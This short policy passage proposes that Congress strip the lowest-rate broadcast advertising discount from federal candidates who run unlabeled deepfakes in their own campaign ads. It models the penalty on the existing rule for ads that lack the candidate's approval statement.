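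Congress could make candidates who run unlabeled deepfakes in their own ads lose their advertising discount. Shortly before an election, stations must charge candidates their lowest advertising rate. A federal candidate can already lose that discount for the rest of the period by mentioning an opponent in an ad without personally stating that they approved it. If the same penalty applied to unlabeled deepfakes, a campaign that left off the label would start paying more almost at once, and the extra cost would grow with every ad it bought. The rule would still have to survive a First Amendment challenge, but it would not ban any speech or affect satirists, who do not receive the discount.
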